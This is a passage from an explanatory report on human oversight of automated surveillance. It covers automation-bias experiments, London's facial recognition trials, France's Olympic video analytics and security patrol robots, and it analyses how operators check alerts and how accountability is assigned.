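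The first experiment had 60 students. The researchers varied how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped, so that some students could classify about 69% of items correctly by themselves and others about 87%. The two systems had the same levels of accuracy. In the second experiment, 30 students classified the harder rectangles using two systems that were equally good at telling items apart, but one gave far more false alarms.

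| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, few false alarms | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

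The model predicted the order of the results well, but students with poor information and an accurate system contributed far more than they should have. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by following the lights. They trusted the machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The system with many false alarms is the most relevant to patrol work. It caught nearly every defective item but also wrongly flagged 65% of the intact ones, so a red light was right only about half the time. A green light was right 99% of the time, but students gave it far too little weight. The false alarms had apparently made them distrust its green lights too. A patrol operator with the same distrust might waste time rechecking quiet sites.

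These students' results do not show that automation bias is rare, because the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, they had up to 30 seconds to look, and 40% of their items were defective. A patrol operator seldom gets such feedback and may have several alerts waiting. *Check the box!*, which concerns AI in hiring, suggests that people who share a task with a machine may also feel less responsible for it, as they do when they share work with colleagues. An operator who assumes the software has already checked would have less reason to check carefully herself.

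The students judged their contributions fairly well. On average, how responsible they felt rose and fell with their measured share, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. A confident sales presentation might therefore make an operator feel less responsible. Students also rated another person's responsibility in the same situation much as they rated their own.

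The public may be less forgiving after an accident. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which a human and an AI swapped roles in a scenario about hacking bank accounts. Participants saw the human as a greater cause of the outcome, and blamed the human more, than an AI that had made an equivalent contribution. Both papers used imagined cases, but they suggest that if a patient were frightened, the three-second operator would take most of the blame, whatever her share of the decision.

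Investigators could use a later version of the model to examine such a case. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) add measures of how much a person added to the information behind a single past decision and how reasonable the action was. If the operator had only one blurred picture and a label reading "loitering", a low score on the first measure would point investigators towards the people who designed her screen.

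### Explanations, delays and second reviewers

These findings suggest which remedies might help, though Douer and Meyer didn't test any. An explanation such as "stood still for five minutes" would correct an operator who believed that the software had detected suspicious behaviour, but it would give her no new information about the person. In the ResQu analysis, people have a substantial share of the responsibility only when they add something the machine lacks, for example an independent source of information. The operator could get that by asking the person a question through the robot's speaker or by checking another camera.

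A compulsory delay before the operator can confirm an alert would prevent three-second decisions but would reduce the number of robots she can supervise. If the delay raised interaction time from 60 to 90 seconds, the earlier estimate would fall from ten robots to 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 7. The delay could also harm someone who has collapsed, so the company could require it before the operator sends a guard to question someone, but let her call an ambulance at once.

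The value of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly dismisses 16% of the nine true alerts and wrongly confirms 10% of the hundred false ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | People who get help | People disturbed without need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 7.6 | 10 |
| Both must agree before anyone acts | 6.4 | 1 |
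| Either can act alone | 8.8 | 19 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree makes sense before a guard removes someone from a site, and the AI Act will require something similar for biometric matches. For a possible medical emergency, either reviewer should be able to send help, because an unnecessary visit does much less harm than a missed collapse.

The reviewers' mistakes won't be fully independent, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. The second reviewer should at least decide before seeing the first one's answer. The company can test their independence with staged false alerts. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of these alerts and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, the second reviewer is adding very little.

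## Field evaluations of surveillance in which a person checks the machine

Researchers running an experiment know which alerts are true and can score every judgment a person makes about them, but on a street somebody has to find out whether an alert is true, usually by stopping a person or sending a guard to look. Independent researchers have seldom followed up alerts from patrol robots, but they have done so for cameras in London and at the 2024 Olympics in France. Police in Chula Vista, California, have also published figures on the drones they send to emergency calls.

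### Forty-two alerts in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six trials from the control room and on the street for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. The software scored the similarity between passers-by and people on the watchlist from 0 to 1, and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. Operators then compared the two pictures and decided whether they probably showed the same person. If they thought so, they radioed a description to officers nearby, who stopped the person and checked an identity document or fingerprints.

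Fussey and Murray could analyse 42 alerts:

- Operators rejected 16, and police took no action.
- Police tried to act on the other 26 but lost four people in the crowd.
- Officers stopped the remaining 22. Fourteen were not the person on the watchlist, and eight were.

If all 16 rejections were right, the checks spared 16 people a pointless stop but failed to spare another 14.

The operators became more sceptical with practice. They accepted the first seven alerts in a row, although six of them were wrong, and then rejected 16 of the next 35. Early briefings probably contributed to the initial errors, because officers heard both that an alert alone never proved a match and that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". The places, watchlists and equipment also changed between trials, so experience may not explain the whole improvement.

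Operators also had very little time. At the first site, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person walked past them within seconds of the alert. To gain time, some operators radioed out a description before they had made up their minds, and every time this happened the officers tried to stop the person. When operators disagreed, their policy was to intervene. Once, when the radio and tablets failed, an operator ran after the person himself. It was the wrong person, and a later review found important differences between the two pictures. Fussey and Murray call this pattern a "presumption to intervene".

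In the last trial, street officers received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room, and at least five times they made the final decision to stop someone. Two of these matches were correct and three were wrong. After one of the wrong matches, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room rejected the match only after the officers had stopped him.

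Those stops also happened to show whether some of the operators' rejections were right. The control room had rejected all three wrong matches, but also one of the two correct ones. Nobody could tell whether the other rejections were right, because police don't check the identity of someone they have decided to let go.

The alert threshold may have mattered more than the operators. Fussey and Murray list similarity scores for the last four trials, which produced 37 of the 42 alerts.

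| Similarity score | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.61 or higher | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops in these trials, but would also have missed two of the eight correct matches. This threshold was chosen after seeing the results, and the numbers are small, so it would probably do less well in a new trial. Still, the person who sets the threshold can prevent many mistakes that operators under time pressure would let through.

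Operators also couldn't find errors in the watchlist by comparing faces. One of the eight correct matches was with someone whose case the courts had already dealt with and whom the police no longer wanted.

A patrol robot can wait while its operator studies the picture, and the company doesn't need to station a guard nearby. But a loitering alert is harder to verify than a face match, which an identity card can usually confirm or rule out. If a guard questions a woman standing by a clinic wall and she says she is waiting for a lift, he may never learn whether the alert was justified.

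People might also react to robots as they do to cameras. Officers made eight arrests during the first trial in Romford, in east London, but only two followed an alert from the main cameras. Four of the other six people had hidden their faces or turned away from the cameras, which made officers suspicious. Someone who crosses a car park to avoid a robot could attract the same suspicion, though she may just dislike being filmed.

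### The Metropolitan Police's newer figures

The software is far more accurate now. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the system raised ten false alerts in that time, and none led to an arrest. If most of the arrests followed an alert, about one alert in a hundred was false, compared with at least one in three in the 2019 study.

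It is less clear that the human check has improved. Police spoke briefly to six of the ten people and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. In the earlier trials, officers stopped 14 of the 30 people whose matches they either rejected or later found to be wrong. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but they fit the view that better software and a stricter threshold account for most of the improvement.

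Eight of the ten people were Black. How likely that is by chance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 18 times if the share were half, and about once in 600 times if it were three in ten. The force could help settle the question by publishing an estimate of that share.

Results from other forces look very different depending on whether false alerts are measured against faces scanned or alerts issued. Sussex Police reported 61 alerts in three months, none of them false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*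 (2026). That is an excellent error rate per face scanned, but a 100% error rate among the alerts that reached an operator.

The Met has also tried fixed cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon, in south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, or one every 35 minutes, which implies only about 100 hours of operation in six months. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. Arresting wanted people may have contributed, but crime could also have fallen for other reasons, and separating these effects would require a comparison with similar districts.

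These are the police's own figures. The High Court judges who upheld the Met's policy in 2026 ruled that it was lawful, but did not rule on how well operators check alerts. The main critical report that year came from Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, who warned that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities, according to the Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). Because the police have a programme to defend and Garbett has a political position, another study like Fussey and Murray's, with observers in the control room, would be better evidence than either the police figures or her report.

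### Eight kinds of event at the French Olympics

France tested software that flags events instead of faces, which is closer to what most patrol robots do. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed algorithms to analyse live video to protect sports, cultural and recreational events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law covered the venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. For each event, a prefect (the state's local representative) had to give permission, which lasted a month at most.

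A decree limited the software to detecting eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, presence in a prohibited or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. The law banned facial recognition, other uses of biometrics, and links to other databases of personal information. It also set out a principle of human primacy, under which the software could only draw attention to an event. No alert could by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person, and people had to remain in control of the system at all times.

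The same law required an evaluation, which the Comité d'évaluation published as *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). It covers the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. Their figures come from different periods and use different settings, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Event | Results | Main problem |
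| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence in a prohibited area | SNCF: 660 true alerts, 233 false. RATP: 1,222 true, 324 false | People on a platform could appear to be on the track |
| Wrong direction | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false | One algorithm in Cannes ran with the directions reversed |
| Overcrowding | RATP: 305 true, 41 false. Paris police: 401 alerts, 42 false | High thresholds hid smaller crowds |
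| Crowd movement | Paris police: 2 alerts, none false | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF: 206 true, 423 false. RATP: 42 true, 151 false | Alerts for benches, bins and puddles |
| Weapons | Tested only in Cannes, with many false alerts | Alerts for outstretched arms and pushchairs |
| Fire | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 false | Alerts for car lights and sunlit fountains |
| Person on the ground | Very poor, so Paris police didn't use it during the Games | Alerts for objects of similar size |

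Two of these failures matter especially for the car-park robot. In Cannes, the software classified a pavement as a person on the ground. Elsewhere, it sometimes classified people sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. A robot with the second fault could alert its operator to a suspicious package when it had detected a person who needs help.

The tests date from 2024, and the contracts excluded software that keeps learning after installation. Newer software would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But many alerts were technically correct but useless, for instance because the person in the prohibited area was a maintenance worker. During the Olympics, RATP considered only 11 of its 1,222 true alerts about prohibited areas operationally relevant. Better image recognition alone would not solve this, because the software would need information about who had permission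 to be there.

### How French operators handled the alerts

The software needed people to filter out almost all of its alerts. RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, true and false, and its operators passed only 14 to the security control post. SNCF intervened three times during the Olympics and once during the Paralympics. France's advisory commission on human rights warned in 2024 of automation bias and expected operators to carry out the machine's instructions more than they would check them, but these figures suggest the opposite for alerts.

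The Cannes film festival produced 37,194 alarms, and the operators dealt with 25,639 of them. None required anyone to go and look. The town assigned one police officer to each shift, and the festival lasts about twelve days, so that officer faced roughly two alarms a minute. Nearly a third of the alarms went unchecked, even though the law required human control at all times.

Cannes did better at its Christmas market a few months later, after raising the alert threshold, choosing lower cameras and working more closely with the supplier. The operator had good reason to send officers to check one reported weapon, because the picture did show a sword, but it was a blunt one that someone had won at a fairground stall. As in London, people improved the system most by changing its settings before the alerts came in.

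The Comité d'évaluation considers the software's practical value limited but real. It argues that counting only interventions understates that value, because a quick check can rule out a danger, and because there were enough police at the Games to notice most problems themselves. The software was most useful where few people were around, such as on railway tracks at night or on an uninhabited island near the rowing venue. Patrol robots often work in similar places. But someone also has to be close enough to respond to an alert, and SNCF left the software off in stations where nobody could arrive in time.

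Little is known about what the software missed. The committee repeatedly asked the operators to watch samples of video for missed events, but only some did so, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage abandoned bags, small fires and intrusions. At the island site, the software detected two police patrols that had entered the monitored area. The police checked whether it had missed any others only when the committee asked, and found that there had been only those two. An operator who readily dismisses alerts may still assume that nothing has happened when the software raises no alert, and counting alerts would not reveal this kind of automation bias.

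A patrol robot would make some of these problems worse. French technicians drew a detection zone for each camera and adjusted it over days or weeks. When someone knocked a camera out of position, it produced many false alerts and missed events until staff recalibrated it. A robot's camera moves constantly, so its software can't rely on a fixed outline of the track or the clinic's ramp. But a robot can also move to get a better view. Police at the island site used drones this way to check camera alerts more quickly.

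### From a fifteen-month trial to 2030

The French trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed to continue it for two more years. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension, but it failed. The Senate adopted the final bill, *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (Sénat, 2026), on 5 February 2026.

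A broader security bill known as RIPOST followed within months. Its Article 19 was to extend the trial from 2027 to 31 December 2030 and widen its scope, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. Parliament passed the law in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, lists algorithmic video surveillance among the law's main measures.

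The committee had left politicians to decide whether to end the scheme, extend it or make it permanent. Its findings could support a longer trial, because it thought operators needed more time with the software and tests of a few days revealed little. But a longer trial will be more informative only if someone finally measures the missed events. Some RATP employees also wanted new uses, such as detecting fights, and one wanted to find unlicensed street sellers, which has little to do with terrorism or serious danger. A town that introduces patrol robots for one event could expect similar requests.

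### Drones sent to emergency calls

In Chula Vista, police send a drone in response to an emergency call rather than a prompt from software. The department's own early figures put response times for the most serious calls at 3.9 minutes for drones and 6.3 minutes for ground units. The department also cleared nearly a quarter of the calls drones responded to without sending a ground unit.

The figures show that a drone can often arrive first, but it can't stop a fight or treat an injury. The two response times may come from different kinds of calls. Police are more likely to send a drone in good weather and to places near its launch site, which would make drones look faster. A fair comparison would use calls where police sent both a drone and officers, and record when each arrived.

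The calls that police cleared without a ground unit are harder to interpret. An operator who sees that a reported fight is over saves officers a trip and spares the people involved an encounter with police. But she would also clear the call if an injured person had walked out of view. To tell these cases apart, the department could check for repeat calls from the same place within a few hours, and send an officer to a random sample of the less serious calls anyway.

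The man whose supposed gun was a lighter is the clearest case of an operator's view preventing a mistake. But the operator corrected a member of the public, and we can infer little from this about whether she would have corrected software that had labelled the lighter a gun. A patrol robot's operator could prevent similar mistakes if she can speak directly to the guard before he arrives.

The Met is testing drones in central London that are meant to reach incidents before first responders and stream video, according to Biometric Update. Chula Vista's early figures can't show how well such a service works when software launches or steers the drone. Automation might save time at launch, but it would also remove a person who could decide that a call doesn't need a drone. An evaluation should therefore count the flights a human dispatcher would have refused as well as the minutes saved.

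### What it takes to know who was right

Operators corrected the machine most often when its mistake was obvious and dismissing it had no downside for them. French operators could see that an object flagged as abandoned was a bench. London operators rejected matches between people of different sexes or ethnicities. Operators followed the machine more often when the pictures were ambiguous, the person was walking away and colleagues were already waiting to act. A patrol company can change the last two conditions by having the robot wait and by sending nobody until the operator has decided.

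Few records would let an outsider check this. One SNCF operator received a software alert about a person in a closed railway tunnel, looked at the live video and called a security team, which issued a penalty notice. The notice names the operator who saw the offence but doesn't mention the software. A later reader would conclude that the operator had found the trespasser unaided, and could not count the case as one in which the operator followed the machine.

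For a patrol robot, an evaluator would need:

- every alert, including those the operator dismissed or never opened
- the picture and label she saw, and the rule and threshold in force at the time
- the times of the alert, her decision and any instruction to a guard
- who made the final decision, and whether anyone acted before it
- what the guard found, and any later report from the same place
- results from staged events and from samples of video that raised no alert.

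An evaluator could have used recorded times to identify the London stops that began before the operators had decided. Staged events and video samples would provide a count of missed events, which the French trial lacked.

Keeping all of this would create another surveillance record, mostly of people who did nothing wrong. In the London trials, police were to delete the records of rejected matches within 30 days, which protected those people but destroyed the evidence about the rejections. An independent reviewer could examine a random sample of dismissed alerts before the deadline and record only whether each decision was reasonable. The company could then delete the pictures on time and keep the reviewer's results.

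## Records of patrol robots in service and of public responses

Few owners of patrol robots publish the alerts, decision times and guards' findings that an evaluator would need, so most evidence on robots in service comes from contracts, officials' statements, company publicity and the press. These sources can show where a robot could go, who accompanied or watched it and how the service ended, but they rarely show how well an operator judged an alert.

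### Twenty-one deployments, at least thirteen ended

Proof News found at least 21 security robot deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published jointly with 404 Media in August 2026. Reporters searched news articles and contacted the contract holders. Knightscope, which makes the K5, a cone-shaped wheeled robot, had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

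The count probably misses many private sites, because a shopping centre that rents a robot needn't announce it. Knightscope alone had 23 customers and 52 machines in June 2020, according to company figures on the video-surveillance site IPVM. In 2023 it reported 30 clients in 10 states, according to Gothamist's *The NYPD is deploying a 420-pound robocop*. The share of deployments that ended would be well below 13 in 21 if most private contracts continued, but could be higher if most of them ended.

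An ended contract is also poor evidence about safety, because a client can drop a safe robot that isn't useful or keep one that has hurt someone. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company called this a "freakish accident" and said that the robot had swerved to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. If that account is right, the robot was choosing its own path, and a remote operator could hardly have reacted in time. When reporters asked ten years later whether the contract was still active, the shopping centre didn't respond.

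Journalists also tend to report failures rather than uneventful service. A robot made the news in 2017, for example, when it fell into a fountain in Washington. Local coverage of Atlanta's robot dogs instead favors successes, because much of it comes from the company's founder and the police, who announce them.

### Two officers and a robot at Times Square

New York set unusually clear terms for the K5 that patrolled the Times Square subway station from September 2023. A transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office records what Mayor Eric Adams and other officials promised:

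- The robot would work from midnight to six in the morning, in the main station area but not on the platforms.
- It would record video for use after an emergency or crime, and police could sometimes watch live.
- It would not record audio or use facial recognition.
- Passengers could press a button to speak to a person.
- A police officer would accompany it throughout the two-month trial, after which it would patrol alone.

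The limit on where the K5 could go was easy to enforce. The robot couldn't climb stairs, according to AFP, and ABC7 New York's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024) reports that it couldn't leave the block-long mezzanine. The ban on recording audio depended on people keeping a promise, because it had microphones and passengers couldn't check whether they were recording. ZDNET's *Will an AI-powered robocop keep New York's busiest subway station safe?* reports that the robot had 16 microphones. Police couldn't have removed them all, because the help button needed one.

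The solo patrols never happened. Two officers accompanied the robot at all times, according to Police1, and the service had ended by early February 2024, after a little over four months. The city paid $9 an hour to lease the robot, or $54 for a six-hour shift, but each shift also took 12 hours of officers' time. Officials said the officers were there to answer the public's questions, and Adams also mentioned vandalism.

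The trial is hard to interpret because two officers escorted the robot. They could stop it from hitting someone or deal with a fight themselves, so a trial without incidents would not show that the K5 was safe or useful on its own. Walking beside the robot also gave the officers no control over which passengers appeared in its video or who later watched it.

New York law requires police to publish a proposed policy at least 90 days before using a new surveillance technology and to consider public comments. Police instead added the K5 to an existing policy on cameras. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) accepts that approach for the K5 but finds that the camera policy lacked required information on health and safety. It also recommends that police track whether officers follow the policies when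 they use surveillance technologies, which for the K5 could have included checking that the microphones were off.

The Legal Aid Society's *Statement in Response to Reporting* (2024) called the robot an "unnecessary expense and public gimmick". The police said only that the pilot was complete.

### Garages, an airport and a campus

Four other services also ended. The table draws on 404 Media and Landymore's *Ohio Police Fire Robocop for Helping Make Zero Arrests*. Neither source reports how often anyone watched the robots' video or which functions were switched off.

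| Place | Area and task | Role of people | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dublin, Ohio | One K5, patrolling a parking garage from July 2025 | The public could press a call button; police would respond to incidents | No arrests or tickets; the city ended a two-year pilot in under ten months |
| San Antonio airport | One Knightscope robot, responding to door alarms and scanning badges in 2024 | Employees were meant to receive live video and audio | The airport declined a $21,000 lease after a one-month test |
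| Salem, Oregon | Three Daxbot robots, deterring trespassers in a parking garage | Police received data from the robots | The pilot ended in April 2026 after three months, for lack of funding |
| Tempe, Arizona | Daxbot robots on a campus of offices and other buildings | Unclear whether a person or software spoke | The robots stopped telling one visitor to leave, and later disappeared |

404 Media reports that the Dublin robot worked in a downtown park, while *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests* (Landymore and Knutsson, 2026) places it in a parking garage. The city paid about $67,500 after a partial refund. According to the police, the robot never spotted an incident that required an officer.

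That is a poor result if the aim was to catch criminals, but a robot that deterred every thief would also have produced no arrests. Dublin could have told deterrence from failure by comparing crime in the garage before and during the patrols, and by checking whether drivers reported thefts that the robot had missed. If the garage had hardly any crime to begin with, neither check would reveal much.

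The faults in San Antonio's robot were more basic because they interfered with human control. Landymore reports that the robot couldn't move in a straight line or give employees a working live video and audio feed. Without a picture, an employee couldn't tell whether a thief or a colleague using the wrong door had set off a door alarm, so somebody had to walk over anyway.

In Salem, the robots recorded number plates and photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints had been "drastically down" since the pilot ended, but traffic-calming devices might explain the improvement. If complaints had fallen during the pilot, the company could easily have credited its robots.

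The Tempe robots told a visitor, Adam Pioth, to "leave the premises". He outwitted one on video and kept coming back. Later, he said, the robots stopped, looked at him and slowly moved on. Someone had apparently changed how they dealt with people. People learn to ignore a robot when nobody enforces its orders, which is dangerous if it later tells them to leave because of a fire.

### Huntington Park and the 46 per cent claim

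Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, deployed a K5 robot in a public park in 2019. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* used police records to report that the robot could detect faces, number plates and smartphones, compare them with a "blacklist" and alert police to a match. The records gave no criteria for adding anyone to the list. In *Bridges*, English judges objected to a similar lack of rules on who could be put on a watchlist.

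The police department told the city council that the robot could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal". Matching a face against a list is a much narrower ability, since whoever compiled the list would have decided who counted as a potential criminal before the robot entered the park.

According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, remote users could watch the robot's cameras live and direct it to take actions such as issuing parking violations. The robot kept its data for two weeks, but police could download it during that time, so a visitor's record could remain after that.

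According to paid content from January 2021 on National Geographic's website, crime reports had dropped by 46% and arrests had gone up since the robot's deployment. The excerpt from this advertising includes no comparison with similar parks. The pandemic also changed how people used public places during much of that period. More police attention to the park could explain both the drop in crime reports and the rise in arrests.

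A percentage drop also means little without the number of reports. Falls from 13 to 7 and from 130 to 70 are both drops of 46%. If 20 reports were divided between two equally long periods with the same underlying risk, the second would have seven or fewer about one time in eight by chance. A fall from 130 to 70 would almost never happen by chance, although something other than the robot could still have caused it.

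The owner of a Las Vegas apartment complex, another Knightscope customer, was more cautious. The owner's spokesperson said "No" when asked whether the robot had brought dramatic changes, but called it a great tool, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Security robots expand across U.S., with few tangible results*. The complex had dropped out of the local top ten for emergency calls, but a police spokesman wouldn't attribute that to the robot, according to a forum copy of the story, *autonomous security robots roaming the streets*.

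### From "no human intervention" to a guard company

In *By The Numbers* (2020), Knightscope advertised fully autonomous vehicles that worked around the clock "with no human intervention". The phrase presumably referred to driving, since people in Huntington Park could watch their robot live and give it commands.

By 2026 Knightscope was selling human involvement as part of its service. It bought Event Risk, a nationwide security guard firm, and Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything. In a September press release, Knightscope (2026) announced a guide to every human role in its service, from the first verified alert to the last person on the ground. Bosch (2026) reports in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* that executives told financial analysts in November how they planned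 to combine robots with traditional guarding.

Owning a guard company could let Knightscope station a guard close enough to a robot to respond in time. In the French Olympic trial, the railway left its detection software off in stations where nobody could do so. But a nearby guard can also create pressure to act, as the waiting officers did in the London facial recognition trials. Knightscope also has a financial reason for the change, because it has made losses since it began in 2013 while demand for guards has grown.

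A company's list of human roles doesn't show how much control anyone has, because an operator who spends three seconds on an alert could be listed as the person who verifies it. A customer would also need to know how many sites each person covers, how long they spend on each alert, and whether a guard sets out before or after that person decides.

Human supervision can also be a stage in development. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a logistics company let Asylon test its robot dog at one of the logistics company's sites while an operator walked behind the robot and controlled it from a tablet. This lets people learn where the robot fails before it patrols alone. To decide when to withdraw the operator, the company could set a pass mark in advance, such as 200 patrols without anyone having to take over. New York announced that its K5 would patrol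 alone after two months but did not announce a test the robot had to pass first.

### Who steers Atlanta's robot dogs

The robot dogs that Undaunted Robotic Security supplies around Atlanta depend heavily on people, and the company advertises this. Undaunted launched in January 2025. By October 2026 it was supplying 134 robots to apartment complexes in the area, according to WSB Radio's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). It hopes to expand to Chicago, according to CBS News' *Undaunted Robotic Security looking to bring crimefighting robot dogs to Chicago*.

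Fox 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments* describes how one apartment complex uses robotic dogs. One dog patrols inside the gate and another patrols the perimeter outside. At night, a remote team logs in to the complex's cameras, checks the alerts, and sends a dog if it sees something suspicious. A person can therefore dismiss a false alert before a robot responds, unlike in the Carnegie Mellon design.

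The founder, Bryan Dinner, told WSB-TV that humans control the robots from behind a screen. He told 97.1 The River that the operator drives the dog up to someone and tells them, for example, that something isn't allowed on the property. According to Hypepotamus, the remote team also decides whether to contact local staff or the police.

Some of these people work in the Philippines. In *Flock-Connected RoboDogs*, Hunyar quotes Dinner, who told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Undaunted has operators in the Philippines and the United States, and that most properties choose the Filipino operators because of the price. Hunyar is a fierce critic of the company, but this information comes from its founder.

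Dinner has also said that there is "a person on the other side of every robot", according to IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta*. This probably doesn't mean one operator per robot all night. Dinner puts the cost of the service at about half that of a full-time guard, which would be hard to achieve with an American operator for every dog. Either the operators earn much less, or each covers several robots, or both. A property manager should ask how many robots each operator covers, because an operator talking to someone through one dog can't properly steer another.

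### What human control achieved in Atlanta

On 22 May 2026, at about 3:40 a.m., an operator saw someone apparently trying to break into cars. Undaunted called the police and sent its robots. According to WSB-TV, officers spoke with the operator, confirmed the suspect's identity and later released the 15-year-old to a guardian. The operator could describe what had happened before the officers arrived, which a stored picture might not have explained. But the operator was also a witness, so a mistaken identification could have led to a child's arrest. The footage should be available to both the police and the child's lawyer.

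In one of two company videos that Hunyar describes, a visibly upset woman, apparently having a medical emergency, waits for help while an operator about 8,700 miles away talks to her. Hunyar points out that a guard might have given first aid. The operator could at least keep her company and call an ambulance. Whether the robot made her worse off depends on whether the property would otherwise have had a guard, and Dinner says many of his customers can't afford guards everywhere.

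In the other video, an operator tells a man who is trying to rest to leave "the property". Hunyar thinks the man was on a public pavement. If so, human control did not keep the service within its legal boundary, because the operator gave the order. A geofence could keep the dog on private land, but its voice would still carry to the pavement. Operators would also need a map of where they may tell people to leave.

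The evidence that the dogs reduce crime is weak. Dinner says that one complex went from 40% to 96% occupancy after deploying them, but new tenants may have come for other reasons, such as lower rents or repairs. According to Hunyar, Dinner also wrote about some car break-ins, asked what the robots had done to help, and answered "Actually not much". At the complex in the Fox 5 report, an intruder fled from a dog. This is better evidence that an operator can interrupt a crime, but it doesn't show that crime fell overall.

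In DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, authorised staff at the police crime centre may open live video and audio from private security robots during certain emergency calls, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026). Access therefore depends on the occasion rather than the robot's location. The department doesn't monitor the feeds continuously, and its policy provides for audits.

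The same partnership shows how police can get around that limit. After a drive-by shooting killed a man and a 13-year-old boy in July 2026, police asked Undaunted whether it had seen anyone matching a description. According to WSB Radio, the company shared a close-up of a face from one of its robots, which led to an arrest. A limit on live viewing doesn't cover recordings that a company chooses to hand over, so police could obtain footage from a night when no call justified opening the feed. Residents would need a separate rule on how long Undaunted keeps pictures and which requests it may grant without a warrant.

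### Preset routes in Raleigh, orders in Shanghai and cameras in Dubai

Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering driverless cars as a larger kind of patrol robot. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a proposal for cars that would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to the department's crime centre. People would choose where the cars patrol, software would drive them, and staff could watch remotely.

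Preset routes are easy to publish, so residents could object to one that passes a clinic every hour. If a protest formed along a route, someone at the crime centre would still need the authority to divert a car and enough time to realise the car should avoid that street.

Authorities in Shanghai used robots to enforce a lockdown in spring 2022. *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* (Pusic and Garon, 2024) describes robot dogs that patrolled streets and apartment corridors, telling residents to stay inside, wash their hands, check their temperatures and report for compulsory tests. Drones watched from above. A corridor is much more private than a car park, and residents could hardly avoid a robot outside their door.

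Pusic and Garon don't say whether these orders came from a person or a recording. The difference matters because a resident who needed insulin would have to speak to someone with the authority to let them out. Singapore's anti-smoking robots, by comparison, enforced a minor rule that people could obey by putting out a cigarette.

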